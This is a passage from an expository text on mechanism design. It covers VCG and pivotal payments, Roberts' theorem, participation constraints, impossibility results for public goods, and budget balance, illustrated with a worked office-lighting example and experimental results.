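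Claudio Mezzetti proposed in 2004 to get around the impossibility by settling the payments after people have lived with the outcome. People first report what they know, and the organiser picks the outcome that looks best. Later, each person reports what the outcome turned out to be worth to them, and the organiser uses these second reports to compute the payments. If Ben falsely claims that the lamps are fine, the organiser installs them, and Cleo gets her headaches and reports 6. Ben then pays 11 − 6 = 5 for Bright and is left with 3, whereas he would have been left with 5 if he had told the truth.

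This repair works only if people learn what the outcome is worth to them before the payments are final, which is possible for lamps but not for a bridge that will stand for a century. The organiser must also be able to collect money afterwards. Cleo's second report affects neither the outcome nor her own payment, so she has no reason to lie, but she also has no reason to be careful, and she could misreport to punish Ben without losing anything herself. Reporting honestly is a person's best choice only if they expect the others to be honest.

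Getting people to take part is also difficult. Kunimoto and Zhang (2020), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values*, give an example in which the two-stage mechanism is efficient and leads people to report honestly, but never guarantees that both buyer and seller trade willingly. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (2024) proposes payments calculated from data for situations where people can't observe their final payoffs, or where a second round isn't feasible.

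### A value for every outcome, from everyone affected

Suppose an organiser simplifies the form by asking each person to name one setting and say what it is worth to them. Ana writes 9 for Dim, Ben writes 8 for Bright and Cleo writes 6 for Bright. Bright wins with 14, and Medium gets nothing because it is nobody's favourite. Ben could make Medium win on his own only by writing more than 9 for it, and he would then owe 9 for something worth 6 to him. Medium is the best choice because everyone likes it fairly well, but the form gives them no way to report this.

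A shorter form does no harm if it can still express every value that people might have. The three friends planning a party could each report just their ideal number of guests, because that number determined what every other party size was worth to them. If one friend had cared twice as much as the formula assumed, the form would have had no way to record that.

The list of outcomes can also be incomplete. If nobody thinks of Bright with a screen around Ana's desk, the mechanism can't choose it, however good it would be. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) studies people who are unaware of some possibilities when they report. Its mechanism, like Mezzetti's, sets the payments only after a second stage in which people clarify and report what they stand to gain.

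The mechanism can also miss the social optimum if the organiser leaves out somebody the outcome affects. Suppose Dev sits behind a glass partition and gets the same light, and Dim is worth 8 to him, Medium 2 and Bright 0. Including him, the totals are 19 for Dim, 18 for Medium and 14 for Bright, so Dim is the social optimum. If nobody asks Dev, the mechanism still picks Medium. The same happens if Medium costs the landlord 6 points more in electricity than Dim and nobody counts the landlord.

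Sometimes people would rather not be counted. In a model of pollution from Baliga and Maskin (2003), in *Mechanism Design for the Environment*, a total cut of r in emissions is worth θ√r to a community with concern θ, and each unit of reduction costs 1. Take three communities with θ equal to 3, 4 and 5. The best total cut is 36 units. If they agree to it and split the cost in proportion to their concern, their payoffs are 9, 12 and 15. But if one of them stays out while the other two agree on what is best for the pair, the outsider enjoys the smaller cut for free:

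| Community's θ | Payoff inside the agreement | Payoff if it alone stays out | Cut made by the other two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 9 | 13.5 | 20.25 |
| 4 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 15 | 17.5 | 12.25 |

Each community does better outside the agreement, so the agreement falls apart. Only the community with θ = 5 then makes any cut, of 6.25 units. Baliga and Maskin conclude that an authority must compel everyone affected to take part.

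### Why the payments must have the Groves form

An organiser who wants to replace the VCG payments and still reach the social optimum can change only the Groves term. To see why, we can take two outcomes, A and B, hold the others' reports fixed, and consider what person i might pay.

First, i's payment can depend only on the outcome and on the others' reports. If two of i's possible reports led to the same outcome at different charges, i would always send in the cheaper one, even when it was false. So i faces one price for A and one for B, written p(A) and p(B), and i wants B exactly when

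vᵢ(B) − vᵢ(A) > p(B) − p(A)

Now write L for what the others lose by moving from A to B, which is the sum of their reported values for A minus the sum for B. The social optimum is B exactly when

vᵢ(B) − vᵢ(A) > L

If the price gap p(B) − p(A) were smaller than L, a person whose preference for B lay between the two numbers would get B although it cost the others more than it was worth. If the gap were larger than L, somebody would be priced out of a B that was worth having. So the gap must equal L. Rearranging gives

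p(B) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(B) = p(A) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(A)

The two sides have a common value, hᵢ, that doesn't depend on i's report. The payment for either outcome is hᵢ minus the others' reported value of that outcome, which is the VCG formula. In the office, Ben and Cleo together lose 3 points if the outcome is Medium instead of Bright, so Ana has to pay exactly 3 more for Medium than for Bright.

With more outcomes, the same argument applies to each pair, provided that people's values can be any numbers. Green and Laffont proved this in 1977. Bengt Holmström extended it in 1979 to restricted sets of values, as long as a smooth path within the set connects any two lists of values. If Ana's tastes change gradually along such a path, her payment must stay the same while the outcome does. At the point where the organiser switches from one outcome to another, the two have equal totals. She must be indifferent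 between them there, or she would misreport just before or just after the switch. So her payment has to jump by the amount the others lose, and the path determines the size of every jump. Brown University's *Uniqueness of the VCG Mechanism* states the theorem for connected sets of values.

If the set of possible tastes has gaps, the organiser has some freedom in setting payments. Suppose everyone knows that Ana either has sensitive eyes and prefers Medium to Bright by 5, or has no preference between them. Any price difference between 0 and 5 will lead her to the right choice, so the organiser could charge her 4.90 instead of 3. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* (2025) derives the payments that raise the most money in such cases while preserving the optimal choice. When tastes vary continuously, as they ordinarily do, an organiser who wants to return leftover money or cover a cost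 can adjust only the Groves term.

### What else an organiser could maximise

The organiser might have a different goal from the largest total, such as making the least satisfied person as happy as possible. Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that payments can support very few such goals. His theorem assumes quasi-linear utility, private values, and at least three outcomes, each of which the rule picks for some set of reports. It also assumes that each person's value for each outcome can be any number. Then every strategy-proof rule that leaves nothing to chance picks the x that maximises

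λ₁v₁(x) + λ₂v₂(x) + … + λₙvₙ(x) + c(x)

The weights λᵢ are zero or positive, with at least one above zero, and c(x) is a fixed bonus for outcome x, which may be negative. Neither depends on the reports. The VCG mechanism is the case with equal weights and no bonuses. A few other choices give these results in the office:

| Rule | Dim | Medium | Bright | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights, no bonus | 11 | 16 | 14 | Medium |
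| Ana counts three times | 29 | 26 | 14 | Dim |
| Bonus of 3 for Bright | 11 | 16 | 17 | Bright |
| Only Cleo counts | 2 | 5 | 6 | Bright |

To find each person's payment, apply the pivotal formula to the weighted totals and divide the result by that person's weight. If Ana has a weight of 3, she pays (14 − 2)/3 = 4 for Dim instead of 12. A negative bonus can represent an outcome's cost. If only one person has a positive weight, that person is a dictator.

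By Roberts' theorem, payments can't make people honest under a rule that picks the outcome whose least satisfied person is best off, because no set of weights on people's values and bonuses for outcomes reproduces that rule. The theorem requires at least three possible outcomes. With two, majority voting is strategy-proof even though it doesn't maximise any weighted sum of those values.

It also needs values without limits. Mishra and Sen (2010) give an example in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* with two people, three outcomes a, b and c, and values between 0 and 1. Their rule usually picks the outcome with the largest total value, after subtracting 1.5 from a's total. But if the first person prefers c to b by at least 0.5 and the second prefers b to c by at least 0.5, it picks c. Suppose the first person values b at 0.1 and c at 0.7, and the second values b at 0.95 and c at 0.05. The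 rule then picks c, even though b has the larger total, 1.05 against 0.75. Suitable payments still make the rule strategy-proof.

Rules like this are impossible if the organiser treats all outcomes alike, so that relabelling them would make no difference. Mishra and Sen proved that a strategy-proof rule that treats outcomes alike must maximise a weighted sum of people's values with no bonuses, even if each person's values are confined to a range. If the rule also treats all people alike, their weights must be equal, so it must choose the social optimum. An organiser with no favourites among the people or the light settings therefore has little choice but to use a VCG mechanism, if they want payments that make honesty safe. Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky, in *Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains*, generalise Roberts' theorem to other limited sets of values.

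### Choosing without money

Many groups would rather not charge anyone, but without payments, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that only a dictatorship is strategy-proof if people can rank the outcomes in any order and the rule can pick at least three of them. Baliga and Maskin's proof starts with a strategy-proof rule that picks some outcome y. Suppose one person's ranking changes, but y still beats everything it used to beat. If the rule switched to another outcome z, someone who used to prefer z to y would have gained earlier by pretending to have the new ranking. Someone who used to prefer y to z still does, and would gain now by pretending to have the old one. The rule must therefore still pick y. Repeating this for each person shows that the rule still picks y when the whole group's rankings change in this way. Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite had proved in 1977 that only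 a dictatorship has this property when all strict rankings are possible.

Payments can avoid this problem because everybody prefers paying less, which rules out some rankings of outcome-and-payment pairs. Preferences about brightness are usually restricted in a different way, because people have a favourite level and like the light less the further it is from that level in either direction. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. When the choices lie along a line like this, the group can choose the median favourite, which is the middle one when they are in order. Someone whose favourite is above the median changes nothing by naming an even higher level, and can only move the result further from their favourite by naming a level below the median.

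Hervé Moulin described all the rules of this kind in 1980. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2017) state his theorem in *On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour*. With n people and single-peaked preferences, a rule that treats everyone alike and can reach every level is strategy-proof if and only if it takes the median of the n favourites and n − 1 fixed votes, which the organiser can set beforehand at any level. The two colleagues who were averaging their brightness votes could add one fixed vote at 80%. With favourites of 75% and 100%, the lights would go to 80%, and neither could gain by lying. Under the squared-distance losses used earlier, their combined discomfort would be 212.5, compared with 156.25 at the social optimum of 87.5%.

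Ana, Ben and Cleo all have single-peaked preferences. Their favourites are Dim, Bright and Bright, so the median is Bright, with a total value of 14, while Medium's total is 16. Putting both fixed votes on Medium would make the median rule choose Medium. But if Ana's values were only 2, 1 and 0, the totals would be 4, 12 and 14, and Bright would be the optimum. Her favourite would still be Dim, and the rule uses only people's favourites, so no placement of the fixed votes gets both cases right. The median is the social optimum when everyone loses the same amount for each step away from their favourite. The median rule needs no payments and works for people who have income effects or no money, so a group with roughly equal stakes may reasonably prefer it.

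### What the optimum means when some people are richer

The social optimum is the outcome with the highest total willingness to pay, and a richer person will usually pay more for the same benefit. In Osborne and Rubinstein's extreme example, two rich people outweigh 99 poor ones. Suppose that the points in the office example measure well-being, and that people pay in euros. One euro is worth 1 point to Ben and Cleo, but 2 points to Ana, who earns less. She would then pay at most €4.50 for Dim and €2.50 for Medium.

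| | Dim | Medium | Bright |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total in euros | 6.50 | 13.50 | 14.00 |
| Total in well-being | 11 | 16 | 14 |

Ana's preferences are parallel, so reporting honestly is still her best strategy. But the organiser now picks Bright, solely because Ana is poorer.

The case for Bright is that those who gain from it could compensate those who lose. Ben and Cleo together gain €3 from Bright instead of Medium, and Ana loses €2.50. But nobody compensates her. In the pivotal mechanism, Ben pays €1.50 and Cleo €0.50, and both payments go to the organiser, since paying Ana for her reported loss would reward exaggeration. A defender of the money measure can answer that taxes and benefits are a better way to help poorer people than decisions about lighting, but that answer depends on somebody actually providing the help.

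The organiser could instead give Ana's euros double weight, which Roberts' theorem allows. The weighted totals are then 11, 16 and 14, and Medium wins. Ana pays €1.50, which lowers her well-being by the same 3 points as in the original example. This approach has three drawbacks. Somebody has to judge how much more a euro means to Ana. The weight can't depend on anything she reports, because if it were based on her declared income, for example, she would gain by declaring less. And the weighted choice isn't Pareto efficient. Ben and Cleo would together pay up to €3 to have Bright instead of Medium, and Ana would accept anything over €2.50, so all three would be better off with Bright and a payment of €2.75 to Ana.

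Another reply is to give everyone the same budget of points to use as payment. If the points expire after a single decision, people lose nothing by spending them and will report values as high as their budgets allow. Points therefore need a use elsewhere, such as in next week's decisions. But a point's value then depends on how many a person has left and on what the group will decide later. Ma and colleagues list points schemes among the settings where quasi-linear utility fails, and a person who has nearly run out is in the same position as Ana with her 2 points.

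Giving everyone an equal budget also assumes that everyone has equally much at stake overall. Suppose Cleo cares little about any of the decisions that points can influence, so that a point is worth only a quarter as much to her as to Ana or Ben. She will offer four times as many points for the same benefit, and report 8, 20 and 24 for the three settings. The totals become 17, 31 and 32, and the organiser picks Bright, although Medium would still benefit the group more. Equal budgets therefore remove the advantage of being rich, but they favour people who have little else they want to spend their points on.

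## What differs from an auction, and who gains from taking part

Suppose the building also has one free parking space, worth 9 points to Ana, 8 to Ben and 6 to Cleo. The organiser can allocate it with the same formula used for the lights. There is one outcome for each person who might get the space, and each person places zero value on someone else getting it. Ana gets the space because that makes the total value largest. Without her it would go to Ben, who would gain 8, so she pays 8. This is the second-highest bid, as in Vickrey's auction of a single object.

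| Person | Parking: payment | Parking: payoff | Lights: payment | Lights: payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 8 − 0 = 8 | 9 − 8 = 1 | 14 − 11 = 3 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Ben | 9 − 9 = 0 | 0 | 11 − 10 = 1 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| Cleo | 9 − 9 = 0 | 0 | 11 − 11 = 0 | 5 − 0 = 5 |

In the auction, only the person who gets the space pays. With the lights, Ana and Ben both pay because both are pivotal, and neither gets their favourite setting.

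The payments also go to a different kind of recipient. Ana's 8 points go to whoever gave up the parking space, so the buyer and seller together keep its full value of 9. The light has no seller, so the 4 points that Ana and Ben pay go to an organiser who gave up nothing, and the three colleagues keep only 12 of the 16 points that Medium is worth to them.

Refusing to take part also has a different effect. If Ben leaves the auction, he gets no space and pays nothing, just as if he had lost. But he still has to work under the chosen lights even if he refuses to report a value for them.

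Under the pivotal mechanism, a person who reports honestly never does worse than by abstaining. The outcome that the others would choose always has a price of zero, and an honest report gets the person the outcome that is worth the most to them after subtracting its price. Ana gets 2 instead of the 0 that Bright is worth to her, Ben gets 5 instead of 0, and Cleo gets 5 either way. But this comparison assumes that the other two still use the mechanism. People who are deciding whether to adopt it will compare it with what they have now.

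### The default outcome

The *default outcome*, x₀, is what happens without the mechanism. The *participation constraint* requires that uᵢ ≥ vᵢ(x₀) for every person. In the parking auction, the default is that nobody gets the space, which is worth zero to every bidder. No payoff in the pivotal mechanism is below zero, so everyone is willing to bid. In the office, whether everyone is willing to take part depends on how the lights are set now. Each entry below gives the value of the default and then the payoff under the pivotal mechanism.

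| Default | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dim | 9 → 2 | 0 → 5 | 2 → 5 | 11 → 12 |
| Medium | 5 → 2 | 6 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 16 → 12 |
| Bright | 0 → 2 | 8 → 5 | 6 → 5 | 14 → 12 |

At least one person is worse off in every row. If the lights are already on Medium, the mechanism keeps them there and charges Ana and Ben a total of 4 points. If the lights are on Bright, Ben and Cleo would vote against using the mechanism, although Medium is worth 2 points more to the group before payments. After payments, the group's total is 12 points, compared with 14 under Bright, unless the organiser can find a way to return some of the 4 points.

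If everyone's values were known, a deal would be easy. If the group moved from Bright to Medium, Ana would gain 5, Ben would lose 2 and Cleo would lose 1. Ana could pay Ben 2.50 and Cleo 1.50 and still be 1 point ahead. But the organiser doesn't know what Bright is worth to Ben, and if his compensation depended on his answer, he would exaggerate.

### The cheapest way to make everyone willing

The organiser can fix this by changing the Groves term. Write W(x) for the total reported value of outcome x, and W₋ᵢ(x) for the total without person i's report. Setting the Groves term to the others' reported value of the default gives

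pᵢ = W₋ᵢ(x₀) − W₋ᵢ(x*)

Each person now pays what the others lose from the change, or receives what the others gain from it. An honest person's payoff is

uᵢ = vᵢ(x*) + W₋ᵢ(x*) − W₋ᵢ(x₀) = vᵢ(x₀) + [W(x*) − W(x₀)]

The bracket is the *welfare gain*, the total welfare of the social optimum minus that of the default. Each person ends up with their default payoff plus the whole gain. The gain can't be negative, so nobody does worse than their default. With Bright as the default, the gain is 16 − 14 = 2.

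| Person | Others' value of Bright | Others' value of Medium | Payment | Payoff | Value of default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 14 | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 6 | 10 | −4 | 10 | 8 |
| Cleo | 8 | 11 | −3 | 8 | 6 |

Ana pays 3, Ben receives 4 and Cleo receives 3, so an outsider has to add 4. In general, the group gains W(x*) − W(x₀) once, but each of the n people receives that amount, so the outsider must add the other n − 1 shares:

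deficit = (n − 1) × [W(x*) − W(x₀)]

This sum is tolerable for three colleagues and a gain of 2, but it reaches 99,000 for a village of 100 people and a project with a net gain of 1,000.

If people's values can be any numbers, no other strategy-proof rule that always picks the social optimum can leave everyone at least as well off as under the default at a lower cost to the organiser. Suppose Ana's and Cleo's reports stay the same but Bright is worth 20 to Ben. The organiser would leave the lights on Bright, and Ben would get only his default, so his price for Bright can be at most zero. When the outcome changes, Ben's price has to fall by exactly as much as the others' combined value rises. Moving from Bright to Medium raises that value by 4, so his price for Medium is at most −4, which means the rule has to pay him at least 4. This minimum still applies when Bright is worth only 8 to him,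 because his own report doesn't affect the prices. By the same reasoning, the rule has to pay Cleo at least 3 and can charge Ana at most 3.

The argument relies on the possibility that Ben likes bright light enough to keep it on. If the organiser can rule out such a strong preference, the repair leaves a smaller deficit. Suppose everyone knows that nobody prefers Bright to Medium by more than 2 points. Then 2 points each is enough for Ben and Cleo, and the deficit falls from 4 to 1.

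In an auction, ordinary bidders don't mind who else gets the object, so the bidder most reluctant to take part is one who doesn't want it. That bidder loses nothing by taking part. The pivotal mechanism uses the largest Groves term that keeps this bidder willing.

The deficit returns when a seller can refuse to sell. Suppose Gus owns a bicycle worth 20 to him and 50 to Hana. Under the formula, Hana pays 20, the value Gus loses, and Gus receives 50, the value Hana gains. The outsider adds the missing 30, which equals the whole gain from the trade. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when neither side can be sure a deal is worthwhile, any rule that makes every worthwhile trade of this kind needs outside money, even if honesty only has to be best on average.

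An organiser with a budget could also keep the pivotal payments and give everybody the same flat amount for taking part, which doesn't affect anyone's incentives. In the example, Ben needs 3 points, so giving each of the three people 3 points would be enough. The organiser would pay out 9 points and collect 4 through the mechanism, for a net cost of 5 instead of 4. The organiser would also have to guess the right amount in advance.

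### Why large groups can't pay their own way

Paying people to accept a project requires money from an outsider. Without it, the group has to collect the cost of the project from its own members, and each of them may refuse.

In a project where nobody's value is below zero, a person who refuses to take part ends up with zero, and the repair amounts to counting the government as a participant. This was the second way of paying for Dora, Emil and Fay's project. They paid 24 towards the cost of 30, and the missing 6 is again n − 1 times the gain of 3. The shortfall can grow quickly with the size of the group. Suppose 30 residents each value a project at 2 and it costs 30. The project would go ahead without any one of them, so nobody is pivotal and the outsider pays the full 30.

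The group can raise more money only by turning down some projects that are worth their cost. Xi and Xie (2021) explain in *Strength in Numbers* that a strategy-proof rule with voluntary participation can charge a person at most the lowest value they could have reported and still had the project approved. A higher bar for approval makes more people pivotal and so raises more money, but it also blocks some worthwhile projects. The highest bar is to split the cost equally and let any one resident veto the project, which always covers the cost of the projects that are approved.

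Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that every compromise between these two fails in large groups. In their model, a group decides whether to accept a project, and everyone must agree. Each person's value for the project is private, may be negative, and is statistically independent of the others' values. As the group grows, the probability that it agrees to a project it ought to accept goes to zero. The result covers every procedure, including those where honesty is best only if the others are honest.

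Intuitively, one person's report hardly affects the decision in a large group, so people have little reason to admit to a high value if doing so raises their bill. The group can therefore charge everyone only about as much as it could charge the least enthusiastic person. If some people may not want the project at all, that amount is close to zero.

Norman (2002), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions*, works with a condition that makes this precise. Let F(v) be the probability that a person's value is below v, and f(v) its density. Define

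ψ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v)

Economists call ψ the *virtual value*. It measures how much money the group can raise by letting someone with value v tip the decision. It is less than v because approving the project more often when people report v makes reporting v more attractive to everyone with a higher value, so the group has to charge them less to keep their reports truthful. Payments can cover a cost of c only if the sum of the virtual values, averaged over the cases in which the project goes ahead, is at least c.

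Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 4, so the virtual value is ψ(v) = 2v − 4. The average value is 2, but the average virtual value is 0. If the project costs 0.75 per person, it is almost always worth doing. But the group can pay for it only when the average value is well above 2, which almost never happens in a large group. The table gives the highest chance of approval that any self-financing voluntary procedure can achieve, using a normal approximation for the sum of the values. The last column keeps the cost fixed as the group grows.

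| People | Best chance, cost 0.75 per person | Best chance, cost fixed at 7.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 37% | 37% |
| 20 | 18% | 55% |
| 50 | 3% | 73% |
| 100 | 0.15% | 82% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 95% |

In every row, the project is worth its cost more than 99.9% of the time. Splitting the cost equally and giving each person a veto would do worse than the best procedure. With ten people, the project would go ahead only if all ten valued it above 0.75, which happens 13% of the time.

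The last column goes the other way because the money a group can raise grows roughly with the square root of its size. That is too slow to cover a cost proportional to the number of people, but it eventually exceeds a cost that stays fixed as the group grows. Hellwig (2003) proved that with such a fixed cost, provision approaches the social optimum as the group grows, provided the optimal amount has an upper limit. Without that limit, the amount provided can grow without bound and still be small relative to the optimum. Xi and Xie found strategy-proof rules that cover their cost on average and come close to the best total for large groups, as long as the cost rises more slowly than the square root of the number of people.

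How the cost grows with the number of people therefore matters. Hellwig's result suits a warning siren, which costs about the same whether 500 or 5,000 people hear it. Mailath and Postlewaite describe the case where the cost rises with the number of people, as it does when everyone who lives near a new runway must be compensated. Norman defends assuming a proportional cost because a fixed cost shared among enough people becomes trivial for each of them, and the problem is then no longer significant.

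The result also requires people's values to be independent. Norman notes that if one person's value is evidence about another's, the social optimum is sometimes achievable, because the organiser can check reports against each other. The result further requires a veto or something like it, but there are other ways to refuse. In Baliga and Maskin's pollution example, communities can refuse by staying out while the others go ahead.

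*Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation* (Wakayama and Yamato, 2019) studies this second kind of refusal, where people first decide whether to join and the participants then fund a good that everyone enjoys. As the number of people grows, each person becomes more likely to join a plain collection, where people give what they like, than any mechanism that would be Pareto efficient among those who join. A plain collection can then do better than a mechanism that is better in theory but that few people join.

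### Compulsory taxes and exclusion

An authority that can compel people to take part doesn't need their consent. Norman notes that a mechanism of the Clarke and Groves type can reach the social optimum while either keeping participation voluntary or covering its own costs, and that the difficulty arises when both are required. Clarke's fixed shares drop the voluntary participation requirement, which is why the project left Emil and Fay worse off.

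Large groups become easier to handle once people have to pay. Norman cites work by John Ledyard and Thomas Palfrey showing that simple voting with equal compulsory cost shares comes close to the efficient decision when there are many people. The defence of compulsion is that a resident who loses on one project will gain on others. This is plausible for a town that decides on hundreds of things, but not for a resident whose tastes are always in the minority.

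Excluding people who don't pay is a milder form of pressure, and it is possible with goods such as a gym, a park with a gate or a television channel. Hervé Moulin proposed a method for such goods called *serial cost sharing*. The organiser asks everyone what the good is worth to them and offers each person an equal share of the cost. The organiser then removes anyone who values the good at less than that share, divides the cost equally among the rest, and repeats this until everyone left is willing to pay. Suppose a gym costs 16 and is worth 16 to Dora, 9 to Emil and 4 to Fay. Split three ways, each share is 5.33, which is too much for Fay, so the organiser removes her. Split two ways, each share is 8, which Dora and Emil accept.

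People can safely report their true values because a person's report decides only whether they stay on the list, and the others' reports determine the share they would pay. If Emil reported less than 8, he would lose a gym that is worth more to him than its price. If Fay reported 8, she would pay 5.33 for something worth 4 to her. Nobody loses by taking part, and the payments cover the cost exactly.

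In exchange for these properties, the method sometimes misses the social optimum. Letting Fay use the gym would add 4 points of value at no extra cost, but the organiser has to keep her out, because otherwise Emil would also claim to value it at 4. The method can also reject a worthwhile project. The original project cost 30 and was worth 33, but Emil and Fay would turn down a share of 10, and Dora would not pay 30 alone.

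In large groups, Norman found that a single entry fee does almost as well as any self-financing voluntary mechanism. The organiser announces the fee, provides the good if enough people will pay, and admits only them. In the earlier example, with values between 0 and 4 and a cost of 0.75 per person, a fee of 1 attracts three-quarters of the people and exactly covers the cost. The net benefit is 1.125 per person, 90% of the 1.25 that free entry would give. Without exclusion, the net benefit would be practically zero. The fee that raises the most money is 2, which brings in 1 per person, so a project that costs 1.50 per person still fails, although it is worth 2 per person.

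Neither method works for the lights that Ana, Ben and Cleo share. They would have to make the decision private, for example by buying desk lamps.

### An experiment on choosing the decision rule

Hoffmann and Renes (2021), in *Flip a coin or vote?*, tested whether people refuse an efficient rule when they expect to lose from it, in an experiment with 150 people at the University of Mannheim. Groups of three decided whether to carry out a project. In the symmetric version, the project was equally likely to be worth −3, −1, 1 or 3 euros to each person, independently of the others, and everyone got zero without it. Other versions replaced one value with 7 or −7, or used −3, −2, −1 and 7.

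In each of 18 rounds, every person chose between two of four rules. The computer then picked one of the three people at random and applied the rule that person had chosen. The rules were:

- a mechanism in which people report their values, the project goes ahead if the sum is positive, and payments among the three add up to zero;
- majority voting;
- never carrying out the project;
- tossing a coin.

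Kenneth Arrow, and separately Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, proposed the first rule in 1979. Unlike the pivotal mechanism, it bases each person's payment on the average effect their report would have on the others, given the known odds of each value. Honest reporting is therefore a person's best choice only if they expect the others to be honest.

Hoffmann and Renes did not call any rule the default, and they shuffled the order in which the two options appeared on the screen. "Never" serves as the default here because it gives everyone a guaranteed payoff of zero. In the first twelve rounds, people chose a rule before learning what the project was worth to them, and in the last six they chose after learning it.

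Hoffmann and Renes (2016), in *Flip a coin or vote*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, give the choices in the symmetric version:

| Choice | Before knowing own value | Value known, positive | Value known, negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting mechanism over "never" | 77% | 90% | 0% |
| Majority vote over "never" | 88% | 95% | 0% |
| Coin toss over "never" | 46% | 95% | 0% |

Every person who knew the project would hurt them chose "never". Before people knew their values, 76% of those who later drew a negative value had preferred the reporting mechanism to "never". In this version, 7 out of 8 groups contain at least one person with a negative value, as do three-quarters of the groups for which the project is worthwhile. A rule that required unanimous consent after people knew their values would therefore fail most of the time.

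The results were different when the alternative was a coin toss. Even after learning their values, 87% of participants preferred the reporting mechanism in the symmetric version, as did 76% and 73% in the versions with a 7 and a −7. Theorists had predicted this preference, since someone who dislikes the project can't be sure a coin toss will stop it, while a report gives them some influence. A group whose current arrangement is unpredictable may find it easier to agree on an efficient rule than a group that knows nothing will happen without an agreement.

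In theory, the reporting mechanism beats majority voting in every version, but its advantage was smaller in practice. The table gives a group's average total payoff in euros, first in theory and then as calculated from how people reported and voted.

| Possible values | Reporting: theory | Reporting: actual | Majority: theory | Majority: actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3, −1, 1, 3 | 1.59 | 1.18 | 1.50 | 1.34 |
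| −3, −1, 1, 7 | 4.36 | 3.84 | 3.75 | 3.68 |
| −7, −1, 1, 3 | 1.36 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| −3, −2, −1, 7 | 3.28 | 2.93 | 2.02 | 2.24 |

Untruthful reports caused the losses in the reporting mechanism, and in the symmetric version these losses were large enough to put majority voting ahead. People seem to have noticed this, since before they knew their values, 64% preferred majority voting in that version, while 70% preferred the reporting mechanism in the version with a −7. When people chose knowing their values, expected payoffs based on actual play predicted their choices better than theoretical payoffs did. Hoffmann and Renes also looked for a preference for fairness by comparing versions in which the payments fall on those who gain most with the one in which they fall on those who lose most, but found no sign of it.

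The stakes were a few euros, the groups were anonymous and changed every round, and the 45 people in the symmetric version made each choice only once after learning their values. Each person's choice had only a one-in-three chance of counting, whereas a real veto always counts. These limits give little reason to doubt the main pattern, since "never" is the selfish choice for someone with a negative value. It is less clear how colleagues who share an office for years would choose, because they can return favours and may each expect to be on the losing side of some later decision.

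Hoffmann and Renes recommend settling the decision rule before any particular issue comes up. For the three colleagues, that would mean agreeing before anyone knows which desk will be theirs. The rule would still need to leave them better off on average. If each were equally likely to end up with Ana's, Ben's or Cleo's tastes, they could expect 4.67 points from leaving the lights on Bright, but only 4 from the pivotal mechanism if the organiser keeps the payments.

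## Leftover money and how much of it can be returned

The pivotal mechanism leaves Ana, Ben and Cleo with a total of 12 points after payments, compared with 14 if the lights had stayed on Bright, because the 4 points it collects have to leave the group. If the money is given back to them, people take the refund into account when they report their values.

### What goes wrong with a simple refund

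If the organiser returns the money in proportion to what people paid, everyone gets back exactly what they paid and the payments have no effect. Without the refund, Ana could not gain by reporting 15 for Dim, because she would owe 12 for something worth 9 to her. With it, she gets the 12 back and ends up with 9, compared with 5 if she is honest.

Splitting the money equally also fails, though less obviously. If everyone is honest, each person gets a third of 4 points, or 1.33. If Cleo instead reports 6 for Dim rather than 2, Dim's total rises to 15, still below Medium's 16, so the lights don't change. But Ben now appears to be doing more harm to Ana and Cleo by preventing Dim, so his payment rises from 1 to 5. The organiser collects 8 points, and Cleo's share doubles to 2.67.

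A refund preserves the incentive to report truthfully only if the person's own report does not affect it. An organiser who wants to reach the social optimum can adjust only the Groves term, so every such refund is a reduction in that term. The remaining question is whether some choice of Groves terms makes the payments add up to zero.

### Why the payments cannot always balance

Write S(r) for the largest reported total. Adding up the VCG payments subtracts each person's value for the chosen outcome n − 1 times, once in every other person's payment, so

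p₁ + … + pₙ = h₁(r₋₁) + … + hₙ(r₋ₙ) − (n − 1)S(r)

The payments *balance* if this sum is zero for every possible set of reports.

Take two residents and a project that costs 1. If they don't build it, each keeps 0.5, their half of the cost. The best total is therefore S = max(r₁ + r₂, 1), where r₁ and r₂ are what they say the project is worth to them. Balance requires

S(r₁, r₂) = h₁(r₂) + h₂(r₁)

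so S has to split into one part that depends only on the first report and one that depends only on the second. If it did, then

S(0.2, 0.2) + S(0.9, 0.9) = S(0.2, 0.9) + S(0.9, 0.2)

because both sides would equal h₁(0.2) + h₂(0.2) + h₁(0.9) + h₂(0.9). But the left side is 1 + 1.8 = 2.8, and the right side is 1.1 + 1.1 = 2.2. No choice of Groves terms can make the payments balance in all four cases.

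The proof relies on the result of Holmström (1979) that only VCG payments work when values can vary continuously. It therefore requires values to range over an interval, such as 0 to 1, even though it compares only two of them. If 0.2 and 0.9 were the only possible values, the residents would not need payments. They could build the project whenever either of them reported 0.9, and neither could gain by lying.

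The same kind of comparison uses more cases when there are more people. For three people who each value the project at 0 or 1, balance would require S(0,0,0) − 3S(0,0,1) + 3S(0,1,1) − S(1,1,1) to be zero, because the Groves terms cancel in this sum. The sum is 1 − 3 + 6 − 3 = 1, so balance is impossible.

Payments can balance for some decisions. The three friends planning a party valued y guests at ay − y²/2, where a is the number of guests a friend would like best. The best total is then a quadratic function of the reports, and the three-person comparison is always zero. Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, credit Groves and Loeb with showing that payments can balance for values of this shape when there are at least three people. For the three friends, payments balance when each friend's refund is a twelfth of the squared difference between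 the other two friends' ideal numbers.

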